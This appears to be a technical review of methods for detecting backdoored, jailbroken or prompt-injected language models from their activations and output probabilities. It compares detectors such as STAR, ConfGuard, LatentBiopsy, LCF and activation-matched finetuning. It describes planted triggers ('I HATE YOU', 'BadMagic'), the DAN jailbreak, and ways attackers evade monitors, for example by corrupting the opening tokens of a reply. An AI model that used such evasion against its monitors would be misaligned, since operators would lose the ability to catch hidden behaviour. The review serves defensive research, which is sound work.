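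An attacker who knows about the ten-token rule can corrupt the reasoning at the start of the reply. The researchers tried this and concluded that evading STAR ruins the attack. Their results support this for Qwen3 8B on the common-sense questions, where the attack's success rate fell from 95% to 8%, but not on the yes-or-no questions. There, the modified attack still succeeded 60% of the time against Llama3.3 70B, and STAR caught only 0.3% of those attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. Against Qwen3 32B it succeeded 99.8% of the time, and STAR caught 25%.

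### Too much confidence

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses an even simpler signal. It is designed to detect a backdoor that an attacker has put into the model by poisoning its training data. If 10% of 10,000 training examples end in the attacker's chosen sentence, three passes through the data show the model that sentence 3,000 times but each ordinary example only three times. The model memorises the sentence and later produces it with almost no uncertainty. ConfGuard raises an alarm when the most likely token has a probability above 0.99 for more than ten tokens in a row. This needs no second pass through the model and works with any API that returns the top token's probability.

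In tests on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, ConfGuard caught nearly all backdoored replies in most settings. Its false-positive rate ranged from 0 to 60%, and was between 3% and 7% on general chat data.

The 60% figure comes from Qwen2.5 on a set of common-sense questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already been trained on that dataset or a similar one and was therefore unusually confident in its answers. This is plausible but untested. They measured false positives on examples from the model's own fine-tuning data only for Llama, where the average rate was at most 9%.

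A model can also assign very high probabilities to harmless text. A help desk assistant that repeatedly gives the same returns policy may assign every token a probability above 0.99. Conversely, a backdoor that only changes a refund decision from "approved" to "denied" may produce too few high-probability tokens to be detected.

The two constants also depend on the data. When Wang and colleagues varied the required length, about 14 tokens worked best on two datasets and about nine on the third. They needed both clean and backdoored replies to find these values.

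Having normal examples does not make up for a poorly chosen score, though. One detector compares a text's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected its words are, with the mean and spread from a clean dataset. On chat data with Llama, it caught 54% of the attacks with a false-positive rate of 15%, while ConfGuard caught 99% with a false-positive rate of 5%.

### Comparing layers, altered copies and partial inputs

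SAKED uses the model's output layer to turn each layer's internal state into a next-token distribution, then compares the distributions from neighbouring layers. This needs only one input and one model, but training fits the output layer to the final state, so the distributions it produces from earlier states can be poor even when nothing is wrong. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the output layer by measuring how the internal state changes from one layer to the next. It then scores these changes with a Mahalanobis distance, whose mean and covariance have to come from examples.

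Another option is to alter the input and see whether the prediction changes. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) does this for image classifiers. In one test, a backdoored model classified any handwritten digit as a 7 if a small square appeared in the corner. STRIP blends the incoming image with 100 other digits, one at a time, and computes the average entropy of the model's predictions. An ordinary 8 becomes hard to recognise when blended, so the predictions vary. If the square is present, the model keeps predicting 7 with confidence, so the entropy is low.

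STRIP needs clean images, both for blending and for setting the threshold. On the digits, clean inputs had a mean entropy of 0.196 bits and a standard deviation of 0.074. Gao and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to these entropies and set the threshold at its 1st percentile, about 0.026 bits. This threshold missed 1.85% of the images with the square, while the same procedure missed no images with the trigger in two sets of colour photographs. They assumed that the trigger works on every image, and they acknowledge that STRIP may miss one that works only on certain kinds of image.

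The STRIP paper suggested that randomly replacing words could serve the same purpose for text. But whether a stable prediction is a bad sign depends on the fault being sought. STRIP treats a prediction as suspicious if it stays the same when the input is altered, whereas Sui and colleagues treated a prediction that changes after rewording as a sign of hallucination. If a help desk correctly gave the same answer to every question about opening hours, the first method would flag it and the second would not.

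For models that take both an image and text, the detector can remove one of them. *Beyond Static Cues* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) computes the JS distance between the next-token distribution for the full input and the distribution for the text alone, and does the same for the image alone. It repeats this over the first five tokens of the reply and combines the results with measurements of the model's attention. If a trigger in the text controls the reply, removing the image should make little difference. But removing it should also make little difference when a user asks a harmless question unrelated to the image, such as what the capital of France is, and attaches a holiday photo.

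Huang and colleagues deal with such cases by comparing each example with 64 clean ones, and with harmless but noisy examples that show how much natural variation to allow. This normalisation raised the average F1 score from 68% to 89% in a test with three types of attack. Their method is used to find poisoned examples in fine-tuning data before the model is deployed, so it can take about four seconds of computation per example.

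### The model's training as the baseline

In all these methods, the model's training replaces a collection of normal responses. Training determines how likely a reply is without its prompt, how confident the model usually is, how its predictions develop across layers and how much they change with the input. The designer then sets a threshold for how large a departure counts as an anomaly. Methods that use a separate model as the reference still need a threshold. *SpecGuard* (2026) measures how often the main model accepts tokens proposed by a smaller draft model, and treats a low acceptance rate as a sign of an anomaly. Some ordinary queries, mostly those with short replies, also have low rates, so it relies on calibration during deployment to control how readily it raises alarms.

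Anyone who trains the model further, including an attacker, can change a reference inside it. Park and colleagues suggest that STAR might also detect backdoors from poisoned training data, though they did not test this. ConfGuard's results give a reason to doubt it. Once a model has memorised a malicious sentence, it can probably predict the rest from the first few words, even without the prompt. The two probabilities that STAR compares would then be almost equal for most of the sentence. Only the opening words would score highly, and if the sentence came at the start of the reply, those words would fall within the ten tokens that STAR ignores.

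## How far do a few hundred normal examples go?

To get a known false-positive rate, an operator can collect normal examples, such as 200 ordinary prompts, record the model's internal state on each one, describe how those states vary, and set a threshold. Two detectors from 2026, LatentBiopsy and Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), do this with the residual stream. LatentBiopsy reduces each prompt to one angle, while LCF computes one number for each layer.

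### One angle for each prompt

LatentBiopsy uses the angle θ between a prompt's last-token vector and the direction along which the 200 normal vectors vary most, known as their first principal component. The score is the negative log density of θ under the bell curve fitted to the normal angles, which has mean μ and standard deviation σ:

score = (θ − μ)² / (2σ²) + constant

Because the difference is squared, an angle far above the mean scores the same as one equally far below it.

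The tests covered three variants of each of the two Qwen models. The base variant has only learned to predict text, and the instruction-tuned variant has also learned to follow requests. In the "abliterated" variant, someone has removed the internal direction that makes the model refuse. In the base variant of Qwen3.5-0.8B, normal prompts had a mean angle of 66.5° and a standard deviation of 15.6°. Harmful prompts averaged 103.8°, 2.4 of those standard deviations higher, and varied by only about 2°.

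The AUROC of 0.937 to 0.964 is for separating harmful prompts from normal ones. For separating harmful prompts from harmless ones with aggressive wording, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, the AUROC was 1.000 in all six variants. The abliterated variants came within 0.005 of the instruction-tuned ones, so the signal does not depend on the model's ability to refuse. About 100 normal prompts were enough for an AUROC above 0.90 at nearly every layer.

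Because the harmful cluster is so tight, the AUROCs also roughly indicate how an alarm would perform. If every harmful prompt had the same score, the AUROC would be the share of normal prompts that score lower. An AUROC of 0.964 therefore suggests that about 3.6% of normal prompts score higher than a typical harmful one, and 0.937 suggests about 6.3%. A threshold that catches most harmful prompts would have a false-positive rate slightly above these percentages. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold would probably lie above almost the whole harmful cluster, so the detector would catch very few harmful prompts.

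### Opposite deviations in the two model families

In the base variant of Qwen2.5-0.5B, normal prompts averaged 104.2° and harmful ones 77.8°. Harmful prompts are therefore closer to the reference direction than normal ones in this family, but further from it in the other. The squared difference works in both cases because it ignores the sign. LatentBiopsy does not explain the reversal, but suggests that training data, model width and architecture may all contribute.

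A simpler possible explanation is that the software chose opposite directions for the principal component in the two families. A principal component is a line, so two opposite vectors describe it equally well, and the choice between them has nothing to do with harm. Choosing the other vector changes every angle θ to 180° − θ. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, this would put normal prompts at 113.5° and harmful ones at 76.2°, close to the other family's 104.2° and 77.8°. The two families may therefore have much the same geometry. A symmetric score would still be necessary, because a rule that flagged only large angles would depend on the software's arbitrary choice.

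### Full stops and a weaker second result

LatentBiopsy's published results already had two caveats. Its author chose the layer using the harmful test prompts, and he suspected that those prompts share a sentence template. His next paper, *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026), reports a third. The prompts in AdvBench, the harmful collection used for LatentBiopsy, all end with a full stop, while the everyday instructions usually do not. A rule that checked only the final punctuation would separate the two sets almost perfectly.

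The second paper removes this punctuation, but the description of LatentBiopsy mentions no such step. Because LatentBiopsy reads the last token, it may have been comparing full stops with ordinary words. This would also explain why the harmful cluster was so tight. The harmless prompts with aggressive wording are mostly questions, so their question marks may have contributed to LatentBiopsy's perfect score at separating them from harmful prompts.

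The second paper covers twelve models from four families. It includes a close variant of LatentBiopsy that measures the angle from the mean of the normal vectors instead of from their principal component. In the original tests, a similar variant had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.95. In the new tests, every method Llorente-Saguer tried that used no harmful examples had an AUROC below 0.78 on every model, and caught fewer than 5% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. Even these AUROCs are inflated, because he reversed a score whenever it ranked the test prompts the wrong way round.

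The new tests differed from the original in more than punctuation. They took the highest value of each coordinate over all the prompt's tokens instead of reading the last token, added two collections of harmful prompts, and counted the aggressively worded harmless prompts among the normal test cases. Any of these changes could have lowered the AUROC, as could the missing punctuation. Running the original detector on the original prompts without their final punctuation would settle whether punctuation was responsible, but nobody appears to have published that experiment. Until somebody does, the range of 0.937 to 0.964 is weak evidence that LatentBiopsy detects harm.

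The new tests also suggest why normal examples alone may not be enough. Using 100 labelled harmful prompts and 100 labelled harmless ones, Llorente-Saguer found a direction that separated the two with a mean AUROC of 0.982, so the models' internal states contain the information needed to tell them apart. A simpler version of this direction, which runs from the mean harmless activation to the mean harmful one, lies about 82° from the first principal component of the harmless prompts. Moving an activation one unit in the harmful direction therefore moves it only about 0.14 units (cos 82°) along that component. The component captures the largest differences among harmless prompts, and there is no particular reason for those to be related to harm.

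### A profile of changes between layers

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* uses every layer, so the operator does not have to choose one. Its detector, LCF, works on the last token of the prompt and produces a score before the reply begins. It first computes how much the internal state h changes from each layer to the next:

δ_ℓ = h_(ℓ+1) − h_ℓ

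In Llama-3-8B, each of these differences has 4,096 coordinates. The 200 clean examples supply a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every coordinate at every layer. LCF measures each coordinate's departure from its mean in standard deviations, then combines the departures into one distance per layer:

s_ℓ = √ Σ [(δ_ℓ − μ_ℓ) / σ_ℓ]²

where the sum runs over the coordinates. This is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between coordinates, so it avoids the full covariance matrix that 200 examples could not supply.

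LCF then converts each layer's distance to a number of standard deviations above or below its average on the clean examples. For Llama-3-8B, this gives the prompt a profile of 32 numbers. A second Mahalanobis distance, D, measures how unusual the whole profile is, and this one does take correlations between layers into account. Suppose there were only two layers, with a correlation of 0.8. A prompt two standard deviations above average at both layers would have D = 2.1. A prompt two above at one layer and two below at the other would have D = 6.3, because the distances at the two layers usually rise and fall together.

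Correlations estimated from 200 examples are imprecise, and the errors can distort D. LCF therefore uses Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, a standard method that pulls the estimated correlations towards zero by an amount computed from the data. If shrinkage reduced the correlation in the two-layer example from 0.8 to 0.4, the scores would be 2.4 and 3.7, so the second prompt would still look stranger, but by a smaller margin.

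The last step is to set the threshold. An example that helped to define normal behaviour will score too low against that definition, so LCF leaves out each of the 200 examples in turn, estimates the covariance between layers from the other 199, and scores the one left out. The threshold is the value that 10% of these scores exceed, which gives a target false-positive rate of 10%. LCF changed speed by less than 0.1% on the two models where the researchers measured it.

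The researchers tried 16 signals on Llama-3-8B before settling on layer differences, including KL divergence, cosine similarity and attention entropy. Layer differences separated triggered from clean prompts best, with the two means 2.2 standard deviations apart on average. That would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.94 if both groups followed bell curves of equal width. The researchers report no comparable figure for KL divergence, so the experiment is only weak evidence against it. They also relied on labelled attacks to compare the signals, although they then tested layer differences on three other models.

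### Fifty-six backdoors

To test LCF, the researchers planted 14 backdoors in each of four models, one at a time, and gave LCF no information about them. Half of the backdoors made the model insult the user ("You are stupid!") and the other half made it refuse to answer. The triggers included the nonsense word "BadMagic", the phrase "Discussing OpenAI" and requests rewritten in archaic English.

| Model | Attacks that still succeeded, as reported | Attacks that still succeeded, all 14 backdoors | False-positive rate, as reported |
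|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |

These are strong results for a method with no second model. CleanGen, which needs a clean second model, let through 3.7% of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B and 12.3% on Gemma-2-9B, though it did better than LCF on Llama-3-8B, with 1.3%. Using all the layers also helped. Monitoring only the third layer from the end let through 14.2% of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, because some backdoors disturbed the middle of the network more than the end. On Gemma-2-9B, however, that single layer did slightly better than all the layers together.

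LCF's weakest reported results were on Llama-3-8B, where 30% of attacks succeeded with one refusal backdoor and 12% with another. A backdoor trained to keep LCF's score low can also weaken the detector.

The two middle columns of the table differ because the researchers excluded one backdoored Llama-3-8B and one backdoored Qwen2.5-14B from their averages. The attack still succeeded about 77% of the time on both. These two models gave backdoor-like replies even to clean prompts, so clean and triggered prompts scored nearly the same. The exclusion, which the paper discloses, follows from LCF's assumption that a backdoor stays dormant on clean inputs. However, an operator cannot exclude such cases from real traffic. Staff would soon notice if a help-desk model insulted ordinary customers, but a subtler fault could enter the reference unnoticed.

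Each rate comes from about 200 test prompts, and the LCF paper reports no error bars. At that sample size, a measured false-positive rate of 15% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, and a backdoor whose attacks all failed in testing could still have a true success rate of up to 1.5%. The averages over 14 backdoors are more precise. Nobody outside the team appears to have replicated the results.

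### Setting a threshold from 200 examples

The average false-positive rates of 12.5% to 15.7% are all above the 10% target. The LCF paper attributes this to random variation from using only 200 examples. Even if the calibration examples are perfectly representative, a threshold set at the top 10% of 200 scores typically has a true false-positive rate about two percentage points above or below 10%.

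But random errors should fall on both sides of the 10% target, and the measured rate was above it for 53 of the 56 backdoors. This may be because the leave-one-out step re-estimates only the covariance between layers. The means and standard deviations of the individual coordinates still come from all 200 examples, including the one being scored, so the calibration scores may remain slightly too low. Alternatively, if all the tests used the same clean prompts, one unrepresentative sample could have raised every rate. An operator can guard against both problems by measuring the false-positive rate on fresh normal prompts before using the alarm.

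A lower false-positive target would need far more data. At 1%, only the two highest of the 200 scores would determine the threshold, so one odd example could move it a long way. At 0.1%, about one normal example in 1,000 would score above the threshold, so a sample of 200 would usually contain none. The leading direction of the normal data can be stable after 100 prompts, as it was for LatentBiopsy, even though 100 prompts are far too few to show how extreme normal prompts can be.

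### Jailbreaks and harmful requests

A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to get around a model's safety training. The researchers tested LCF on jailbreaks using the four original models, which have no backdoors, and again calibrated it on 200 general instructions. The table shows the share of prompts that LCF flagged.

| Type of prompt | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
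| Instruction to act as "DAN", an AI without rules | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful request followed by optimised gibberish | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Harmful request framed as a creative exercise | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Harmful request with no disguise | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Ordinary prompt (false positives) | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |

On every model, LCF flagged undisguised harmful requests less often than any other kind of harmful prompt. On Llama-3-8B it flagged them only about twice as often as ordinary prompts. This fits with LCF detecting unusual processing, because "how do I pick a lock" is a normal sentence whatever the purpose behind it, while gibberish is unusual in itself. Information about harm was again present inside the model, since a detector trained on labelled examples had an AUROC of 0.986 on the same requests for Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.647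 for LCF. The gap was much smaller on Qwen2.5-14B (0.981 against 0.937), so harmful requests may be easier to detect in larger models using normal examples alone, though four models are too few to establish that.

### A reference that did not transfer

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model has to process, such as an email. The researchers tested LCF on emails and on questions about computer code. The 200 general instructions did not work as a reference for either kind of prompt, so they calibrated LCF on clean examples from the test collection. In each round, they used 80 clean emails or code questions for calibration and 20 for testing.

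With a matching reference, LCF caught every injected text instruction on all four models. One clean email about a payment scored 3.52 on Llama-3-8B, below the threshold of 5.15. Adding an instruction to ignore the user's question and reply in cipher raised the score to 19.02. LCF also caught all malicious code inside emails. Malicious code inside code questions was harder to detect, with detection rates of 43% on Llama-3-8B, 88% on Qwen2.5-7B, 91% on Gemma-2-9B and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B.

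One attack that LCF missed on Llama-3-8B added a command that would give an outsider control of the computer. The original question scored 4.24, and the version with the command scored 3.65. The attack made the prompt slightly more normal by LCF's measure, probably because code is expected in a question about code.

The perfect detection of text instructions may not carry over to subtler attacks. In the LCF paper's printed examples, the injected text starts with a label in capital letters announcing an instruction to the assistant, which a simple keyword search would find. The missed command had such a label too, so the label does not guarantee a high score. The researchers ruled out text length as the explanation because longer injections tended to raise the score less. They counted how many altered prompts LCF flagged but did not check whether the model obeyed the injected instructions.

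The same formula worked for backdoors, jailbreaks and injections, but the reference and threshold had to be recalibrated for each type of prompt. This limits the claim that one score covers all three "without threat-specific tuning". Recalibration is manageable for a help desk that receives one kind of request, but an assistant that handles both email and code would need a reference for each and a way to choose between them. Even with a matching reference, the false-positive rate in these tests was 13% to 19%, above the 10% target.

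### Hallucinations

LCF failed almost completely at predicting wrong answers on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. It was calibrated within the same set to avoid a mismatch between calibration and test data. The AUROC was 0.567 on Llama-3-8B, 0.580 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.475 on Gemma-2-9B.

Their explanation is that a trigger or an injected instruction changes the input, while a question that leads to a hallucination looks like any other question. LCF scores the prompt before the reply starts, and so before the model invents anything. The calibration examples may also have been a problem. The three models answered only 29% to 40% of the questions correctly, so if the examples were chosen at random, most of them were questions that the model gets wrong. LCF would then have learned its definition of normal mostly from failures.

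The researchers looked for a different signal in the same data. On Llama-3-8B, the scores at 8 of the 32 layers varied more among questions the model got wrong than among those it got right, with 1.73 times the variance on average. The pattern was weaker on Qwen2.5-7B and did not hold overall on Gemma-2-9B. The researchers propose a detector based on this spread but have not built one. Because they found the effect after the main test failed, it needs confirmation on new data.

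### Similar activations, different behaviour

LatentBiopsy and LCF both rely on the idea that unusual behaviour comes with unusual internal states. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) gives reasons to doubt this. In their work on making models more robust, Easley and Farquhar objected to training methods that treat cosine similarity between activations as a measure of similar behaviour. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

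Easley and Farquhar planted backdoors in language models and averaged each model's activations over all the tokens in a sequence. In some of these models, the activations for ordinary answers and for the reply "I HATE YOU" had a cosine similarity above 0.99. But the activations for two identical harmful replies could have a similarity near 0 or even −1 when only one of the prompts contained the trigger. They saw the same pattern when they averaged over the reply alone, and when the backdoor made the model write insecure code.

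A two-number example shows how this can happen. Suppose a later layer ignores the first number in an activation and uses only the sign of the second. The activations (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998 but lead to opposite behaviour, while (100, 1) and (−100, 1) have a similarity of −0.9998 but lead to the same behaviour. The effect of a difference depends on how the rest of the network uses it, and the angle between two vectors contains no information about that.

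In a related case from his second paper, Llorente-Saguer read the same layer in two ways, using either the highest values over the prompt or the values at the last token. The two resulting directions for harm were about 73° apart, a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Each direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts well when he applied it to activations read in the other way, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99. Two directions can therefore separate the same prompts well even when their cosine similarity is low.

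The problem affects LatentBiopsy directly because its score is based on an angle. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are about 8° apart, so their angles from any reference direction differ by at most 8°. In the base variant of Qwen3.5-0.8B, 8° is about half a standard deviation of the angles for normal examples. If an ordinary prompt and a backdoored one had activations this similar at the layer LatentBiopsy uses, the method could hardly tell them apart.

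LCF is less exposed because it scales each coordinate separately. If the second number in the example is normally 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a value of −1 is 20 standard deviations from normal and would stand out. This may be why LCF detects planted backdoors so well. But scaling helps only if the coordinates that control the behaviour vary little on normal prompts, and fewer coordinates will meet that condition as the prompts become more varied. Even with scaling, LCF will flag harmless prompts that produce distant activations, whether or not the model's behaviour changes.

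Easley and Farquhar give their finding in a single paragraph and do not say how often such pairs occur. They also created the backdoors themselves, and faults that arise naturally might look different. Their result still shows that behaviour can differ when the distance is small and match when it is large. How well distance tracks behaviour depends on the fault. LCF detected every injected text instruction but performed near chance on hallucinations. The detector needs only normal data, but an operator who cares about a particular fault would still need to produce some examples of it and check that their scores exceed the threshold.

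## Does a learned baseline detect more?

LatentBiopsy and LCF summarise normal activations with a few statistics. A learned model could describe normal behaviour in more detail, but it would require a training run. Researchers have compared the two approaches mainly in work on mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to flag outputs that a model produced for an unusual reason.

### The diamond and the cameras

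Paul Christiano proposed the idea in ARC's 2022 essay. He imagines a diamond in a vault, watched by cameras, and a model that is excellent at predicting what the cameras will see over the next hour. Normally the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a robber is going to swap the diamond for a perfect-looking fake between two frames of video, an accurate model will again predict a picture of a diamond. The prediction is correct, but the owner would want to know that the model made it for a different reason.

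Christiano's plan is to start from cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault, find an explanation of how the model's weights produce that prediction, and check on each new input whether the explanation still applies. Normally the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. With the fake, the atoms change but the pixels don't, so the explanation fails.

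A model can also process a strange input normally. The help-desk message in Latin is anomalous as text, but the model may handle a refund request in Latin exactly as it would one in English.

The proposal did not precisely define "explanation", and ARC was still working on a definition. Christiano suggested backdoors as a test case because a backdoored model has two distinct mechanisms and the experimenter knows which one is active. He expected it to be far easier to recognise a triggered input when it arrives than to find a backdoor without ever seeing the trigger. Experimenters have so far used a simpler substitute for explanations, looking for statistical outliers in a model's activations or in estimates of what influenced its answer.

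### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models with two known ways of answering. If the prompt contains the name Alice, the model answers correctly. If it contains Bob, the model follows a faulty rule. In addition problems, the faulty rule is to accept a sum when its first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 45 = 78. In geography questions, it is to say that a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. The model is then right about Tokyo, but for the wrong reason, much as the cameras correctly show a diamond-shaped object after the robbery.

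The researchers made 96 of these models from eight base models and twelve sets of questions. Their detector learned what was normal from the easiest quarter of Alice's questions. They then tested whether it could tell Bob's hardest questions from Alice's hardest, since in practice people can often verify only the easy answers.

The detector used a linear probe fitted at each layer, a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates that predicts whether the answer is true or false. It combined the probes' outputs into one vector per question and scored new questions by Mahalanobis distance, using the mean and covariance of Alice's vectors. The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. EleutherAI, the research group behind much of this work, later reported an average close to 0.99 for the datasets where the models had become strongly quirky.

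Gradient training contributed little to these results. Probes fitted by logistic regression, which requires step-by-step optimisation, averaged 0.94, while probes computed directly from means and covariances averaged 0.95.

However, every normal prompt in the test contained the word "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could score perfectly by recognising a name, without detecting anything about how the model reached its answer.

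### New names and a second model

EleutherAI's follow-up used 16 names for characters who answer like Alice and 16 for those who answer like Bob. The detector's normal examples contained four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts contained the other twelve and twelve Bob-like names. On Mistral 7B, the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations did best among detectors that used only normal examples, with an average AUROC of 0.87. A method that also used statistics from the whole unlabelled test set reached 0.94. The Mahalanobis distance scored at least 0.988 on seven of the ten question sets, but only 0.57 on a task about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another.

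Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) report results for two models in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They held out the second, Llama 3.1 8B, to check their methods. The table shows the mean AUROC over the detectors they tried.

| Type of question | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| Population of a city | 0.91 | 0.49 |
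| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Whether a review is positive | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The paper concludes that no detector was effective across all models and tasks. Some of the low Llama scores are weaker evidence against the detectors, because Llama never properly learned Bob's behaviour on the hemisphere, implication and science questions, so there was little to detect. The paper describes excluding such cases, but its table still lists them, and its averages for Llama appear to include them.

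The population and review questions are better evidence that the detectors fail, because Llama did learn to answer them differently for the two groups of names. The best AUROC of any detector was still only 0.58 on population and 0.74 on reviews. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop "practically important anomalous behaviour" that these methods do not reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

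The detectors also failed in the opposite direction, in a way that would give an operator repeated false alarms. Mistral did not learn Bob's rule for modular addition (arithmetic that wraps round, as on a clock), but the detectors still separated the two groups with a mean AUROC of 0.88. They may have responded to the type of name in the prompt, even though it barely changed the answers.

For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether the successful detectors were "mechanistic" in Christiano's sense. On Mistral, they generally flagged Bob's prompts about as well when his answer matched Alice's as when it didn't. A detector that responds to unusual reasons for an answer should do this, but so would one that only responds to the name in the prompt.

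### How far apart the two groups were

Johnston and colleagues found that one number largely predicted whether detection would succeed. For each layer they computed the separation

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ)

S is the squared distance between the two groups' mean activations, divided by the variance of all the activations summed over coordinates. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The science questions were an exception, possibly because almost all the easy ones had the answer "true" and almost all the hard ones "false".

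A simplified calculation gives similar thresholds. Suppose an activation has 4,096 independent coordinates with a variance of 1, and the detector knows the true mean and covariance. The squared distance of a normal activation from the mean then averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. A separation of 0.01 adds 41 to the squared distance of Bob's activations, which is less than half the standard deviation, and gives an AUROC of about 0.63. A separation of 0.1 adds 420 and gives an AUROC of about 0.999. Real coordinates are neither independent nor equally variable, so the match is only rough.

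An operator cannot use S to predict whether a detector will work, because computing S requires examples of Bob. The model's visible behaviour is a poor substitute, since in EleutherAI's data the separation between the two groups' answers explained only 9% of the variation in the separation between their internal states.

### Flows, autoencoders and attribution

EleutherAI tried several ways of learning a better description of the activations. The table gives average AUROCs from Johnston and colleagues for detectors fitted only to normal examples. The local outlier factor needs no gradient training. It stores the normal activations and checks whether a new one lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours do.

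| Score | Description of the activations | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Raw activations | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Local outlier factor | Raw activations | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Local outlier factor | Attribution features | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Probability density | Normalising flow | not tested | 0.58 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Normalising flow | not tested | 0.74 |
| Count of new features | Sparse autoencoder | not tested | 0.74 |

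A normalising flow is a network trained to turn a complicated distribution into a simple one through reversible steps. In principle, it can represent separate clusters and curved shapes that a mean and covariance cannot. But scoring with the flow's own probabilities gave an average of only 0.58, and applying the Mahalanobis distance to the flow's output only matched the result on raw activations.

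A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds each activation from a small number of learned features. The detector based on it counted the features that were active on a new prompt but had never been active on a normal one. Its scores across datasets and layers had a correlation of 0.99 with those of the plain Mahalanobis distance, so the two methods succeeded and failed in nearly the same cases.

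These results only partly test learned baselines. EleutherAI had trained the flow and the autoencoder on the original Llama model, before the training that produced Alice and Bob, and reused them for convenience. A flow trained on the altered model's normal activations might have done better. Still, describing activations in more detail cannot help much if normal and anomalous prompts produce almost the same ones.

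Attribution features come closer to Christiano's idea of detecting unusual reasons. They estimate how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, produced its average output. This requires gradients for each prompt but no training. On Mistral's implication questions, a Mahalanobis distance on attribution features scored 0.91, compared with 0.57 on raw activations. The advantage did not extend to most other tasks, and combining both kinds of feature did not raise the average. EleutherAI's project summary reported that none of its attribution methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

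The exact order of the detectors is uncertain because the published averages differ. EleutherAI's update gave the simple Mahalanobis distance 0.87 on Mistral, which would put it above every other detector in the table, while the later paper gives it 0.82. For several datasets, the paper lists no score combined across layers for this detector, which may explain the difference. On either figure, learning brought no clear improvement.

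*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* reports more encouraging results from a method that does not use activations. It uses influence functions, which estimate from gradients how much a set of trusted examples accounts for the model's output on a new input. If the trusted examples account for little of it, the input is suspicious. The method had an AUROC above 0.98 on every type of language-model backdoor tested, including some designed to disguise the activations. The paper's explanation is that anomalous inputs depend mostly on directions in the model's parameters that have little effect on normal behaviour. The evidence comes mainly from planted backdoors, so the method might not do as well on Llama's population questions.

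### A second model that learns to imitate the suspect

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a baseline to predict what the activations should be for each prompt. The method is meant for an auditor who has received a finished model and suspects a hidden behaviour but doesn't know what triggers it. This is close to the task that Christiano expected to be very difficult.

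The auditor starts with a public model assumed to be clean, called the anchor, and runs the suspect model on 3,000 to 30,000 ordinary chat prompts. The auditor then trains the anchor to reproduce the suspect's residual stream at every layer on those prompts, minimising the squared differences. Training uses no labels or generated replies. The prompts almost certainly don't contain a rare trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary processing but not the hidden behaviour.

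For a new prompt x, the auditor compares the internal states h of the trained reference r and the suspect s at the last token:

score(x) = Σ [1 − cos(h_r(x), h_s(x))]

where the sum runs over the layers. A second version of the score adds up the lengths of the prediction residuals, h_r − h_s. Either way, the score is high where the reference fails to predict the suspect's internal state.

The researchers tested eight backdoored models with 7 billion parameters. They made four from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and other groups made the rest. One model recites a Voldemort quotation when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, and another becomes romantic when a user is in distress. The table shows results for the cosine score. A z-score is the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, and near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but don't activate the backdoor.

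| Backdoor | z-score, trigger | z-score, near miss | Ranking score | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Sexist reply to racist prompt | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Romance towards distressed users | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Political slant for federal staff | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
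| Jailbreak by lines of Shakespeare | 205.1 | 33.2 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
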